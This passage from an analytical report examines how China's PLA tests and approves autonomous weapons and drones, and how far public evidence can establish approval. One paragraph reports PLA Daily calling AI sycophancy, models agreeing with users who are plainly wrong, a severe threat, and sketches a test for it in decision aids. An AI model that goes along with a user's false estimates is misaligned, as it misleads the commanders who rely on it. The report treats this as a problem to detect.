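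In his 2019 National Day interview with 81.cn, by contrast, Wang Changqin said that troops were operating their equipment boldly and that it had "come alive". His interview celebrated the PLA's progress, while the 2026 article was meant to make commanders train harder, so neither is a neutral account. Similar criticism had appeared by 2021, when Chan reported in *China’s military commanders come under attack for outdated training* that the training of ground troops had not kept up with their automated weapons.

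Soldiers' distrust of a weapon does not prove that it was badly tested. They may distrust a good system because nobody taught them to use it, the explanation PLA Daily emphasised, or they may have seen it fail. A commander might also lock up an expensive drone because he fears being blamed if it crashes.

Storage makes later assessment less reliable because a drone in a warehouse produces no data. Suppose a drone fails on 5% of flights in six units and on 30% in four others, which then stop using it. If all ten units flew it equally often, the failure rate would be 15%, but the rate in records from the six that kept flying it would be 5%, because the units with the worst experience had dropped out of the in-service assessment.

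PLA Daily has also warned against trusting AI too much. According to the South China Morning Post, it called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when they are plainly wrong, a "severe threat". Testers could check a decision aid for this by entering a commander's false estimates of the enemy's position and counting how often the system accepts them. The warning does not show that any PLA approval test includes such a check.

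### What fielding and parades imply

At its September 2025 parade, China showed at least four drones that the state broadcaster CCTV called capable of stealth strikes and autonomous coordination, The Star reported. Spectators could see that these aircraft, or convincing models of them, existed, but not whether the software worked, since a truck can carry a drone with its computer switched off.

Photographs of soldiers using a drone are better evidence of approval, but they do not prove it. The PLA puts equipment through an operational test before fielding finalization, so the soldiers may be using a weapon that it has not yet approved for service. They could also be trying out a prototype or a commercial product.

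An official statement that a weapon has entered service supports a stronger inference. If the programme followed the rules, reviewers judged the weapon's performance and probably its suitability for combat. Their judgment still depends on the test conditions.

PLA Daily (2021) gave an example from an exercise by a brigade of the 72nd Group Army. According to its handbook, a new armoured ambulance could cross obstacles more than 2 metres wide, so a driver sped towards a ditch about 2 metres across. Days of rain had softened the soil, and the ambulance got stuck. The umpires ruled that its four "casualties" had died. The handbook figure may have been correct for firm ground.

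Units sometimes correct such weaknesses after fielding. Global Times' *PLA Army develops artillery calibration robot to improve firing accuracy on plateaus* describes a regiment whose new guns were not accurate enough for combat on a high plateau. A sergeant and his team developed a calibration system using more than 3,000 sets of real-world data. In work that began in July 2025, he and the manufacturer's researchers turned the system into an "intelligent" robot that inspects the guns automatically.

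An early version received a national patent, but a patent is not evidence that the device is accurate. It is unclear what approval, if any, a device developed this way needs before gunners rely on it in live firing.

Local experiments are also hard to compare. UA.News' *China’s PLA brigade introduces mandatory anti-drone training* cites Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, who warned that separate experiments by units could duplicate work and leave them without standard procedures. He was discussing defence against drones, but the same applies to trials of uncrewed vehicles. If one brigade tests its vehicle on a dry road and another tests a different vehicle in mud, nobody can tell from the results which vehicle is better.

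### How secrecy and publicity distort the picture

Classified standards and test reports may contain strict requirements that outsiders never see, which would make Chinese testing look weaker than it is. Promotional reports leave out failures, which makes it look stronger. Authors also fear for their careers and need funding, and these pressures bias what they write in both directions.

Public material can also become unavailable, as the procurement requests did. Databases may restrict what foreign users can read, so a failed search from abroad does not prove that an article was never published. A paper on a sensitive test may circulate only inside the PLA.

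The sources are also hard to interpret because Chinese authors often write about foreign militaries to make a point about their own. Wang's 2019 study of foreign electronic-warfare tests and Yang and colleagues' history of American testing do this openly, ending with recommendations for China. Other articles leave the comparison to the reader. An author who criticises opaque algorithms in the US Army may be hinting at a Chinese problem, or may simply be writing about the US Army.

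It is safer to count such an article, including those in Bresnick's sample, as evidence about China only when the author names a Chinese problem or another source confirms it.

Delays in public reporting matter more for software than for guns. The requests CSET studied were one to three years old when it published its findings. A supplier given six months in early 2023 to deliver a recognition model could have delivered it, retrained it several times and replaced it before outsiders read about the original request.

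### Which sources could settle the question

The table ranks sources by how much they can establish about a real approval, starting with the strongest.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval decision with its test report | Who approved or refused a particular weapon, and on what evidence | How the weapon performs outside the tested conditions |
| Official test report alone | The number of trials and failures under stated conditions | Whether the authority accepted the result |
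| Contract or acceptance notice | What the PLA ordered or accepted, and sometimes the required performance | How thoroughly testers checked it |
| Regulations and GJB standards | The procedure that programmes should follow | Whether they followed it |
| Papers by test units | Methods that military testers have tried or proposed | Whether the methods became routine |
| Press reports of troop trials and contests | That a trial took place, and some of what went wrong | How common the problem is |
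| University papers and voluntary standards | Which methods are available | Whether the PLA uses them |
| Diplomatic papers | What China wants other governments to accept | What the PLA requires of its own weapons |
| Parades, air shows and advertising | That a product or a model of it exists | Whether it works |

A source can rank higher or lower depending on how detailed it is. A purchase request that set a maximum failure rate, the number of trials and the test conditions would be more useful than a one-line announcement that a weapon had passed state appraisal.

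The most useful new evidence would be a state appraisal report on a named drone with a learned target recogniser. It would need to include the network version, the test conditions, the number of trials and failures, and the body that made the decision. Such a report would be even more useful if it documented a refusal, because that would show that the PLA's requirements can stop a weapon its own buyers want.

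Partial evidence would also help. A listed company might tell investors that an autonomous product had passed state appraisal, or a PLA contract might require a supplier to follow CICC's reliability standard. CSET's planned work on robots and autonomous vehicles could find requests with acceptance criteria. A disciplinary case over falsified tests of an autonomous weapon might reveal the results the weapon was supposed to achieve.
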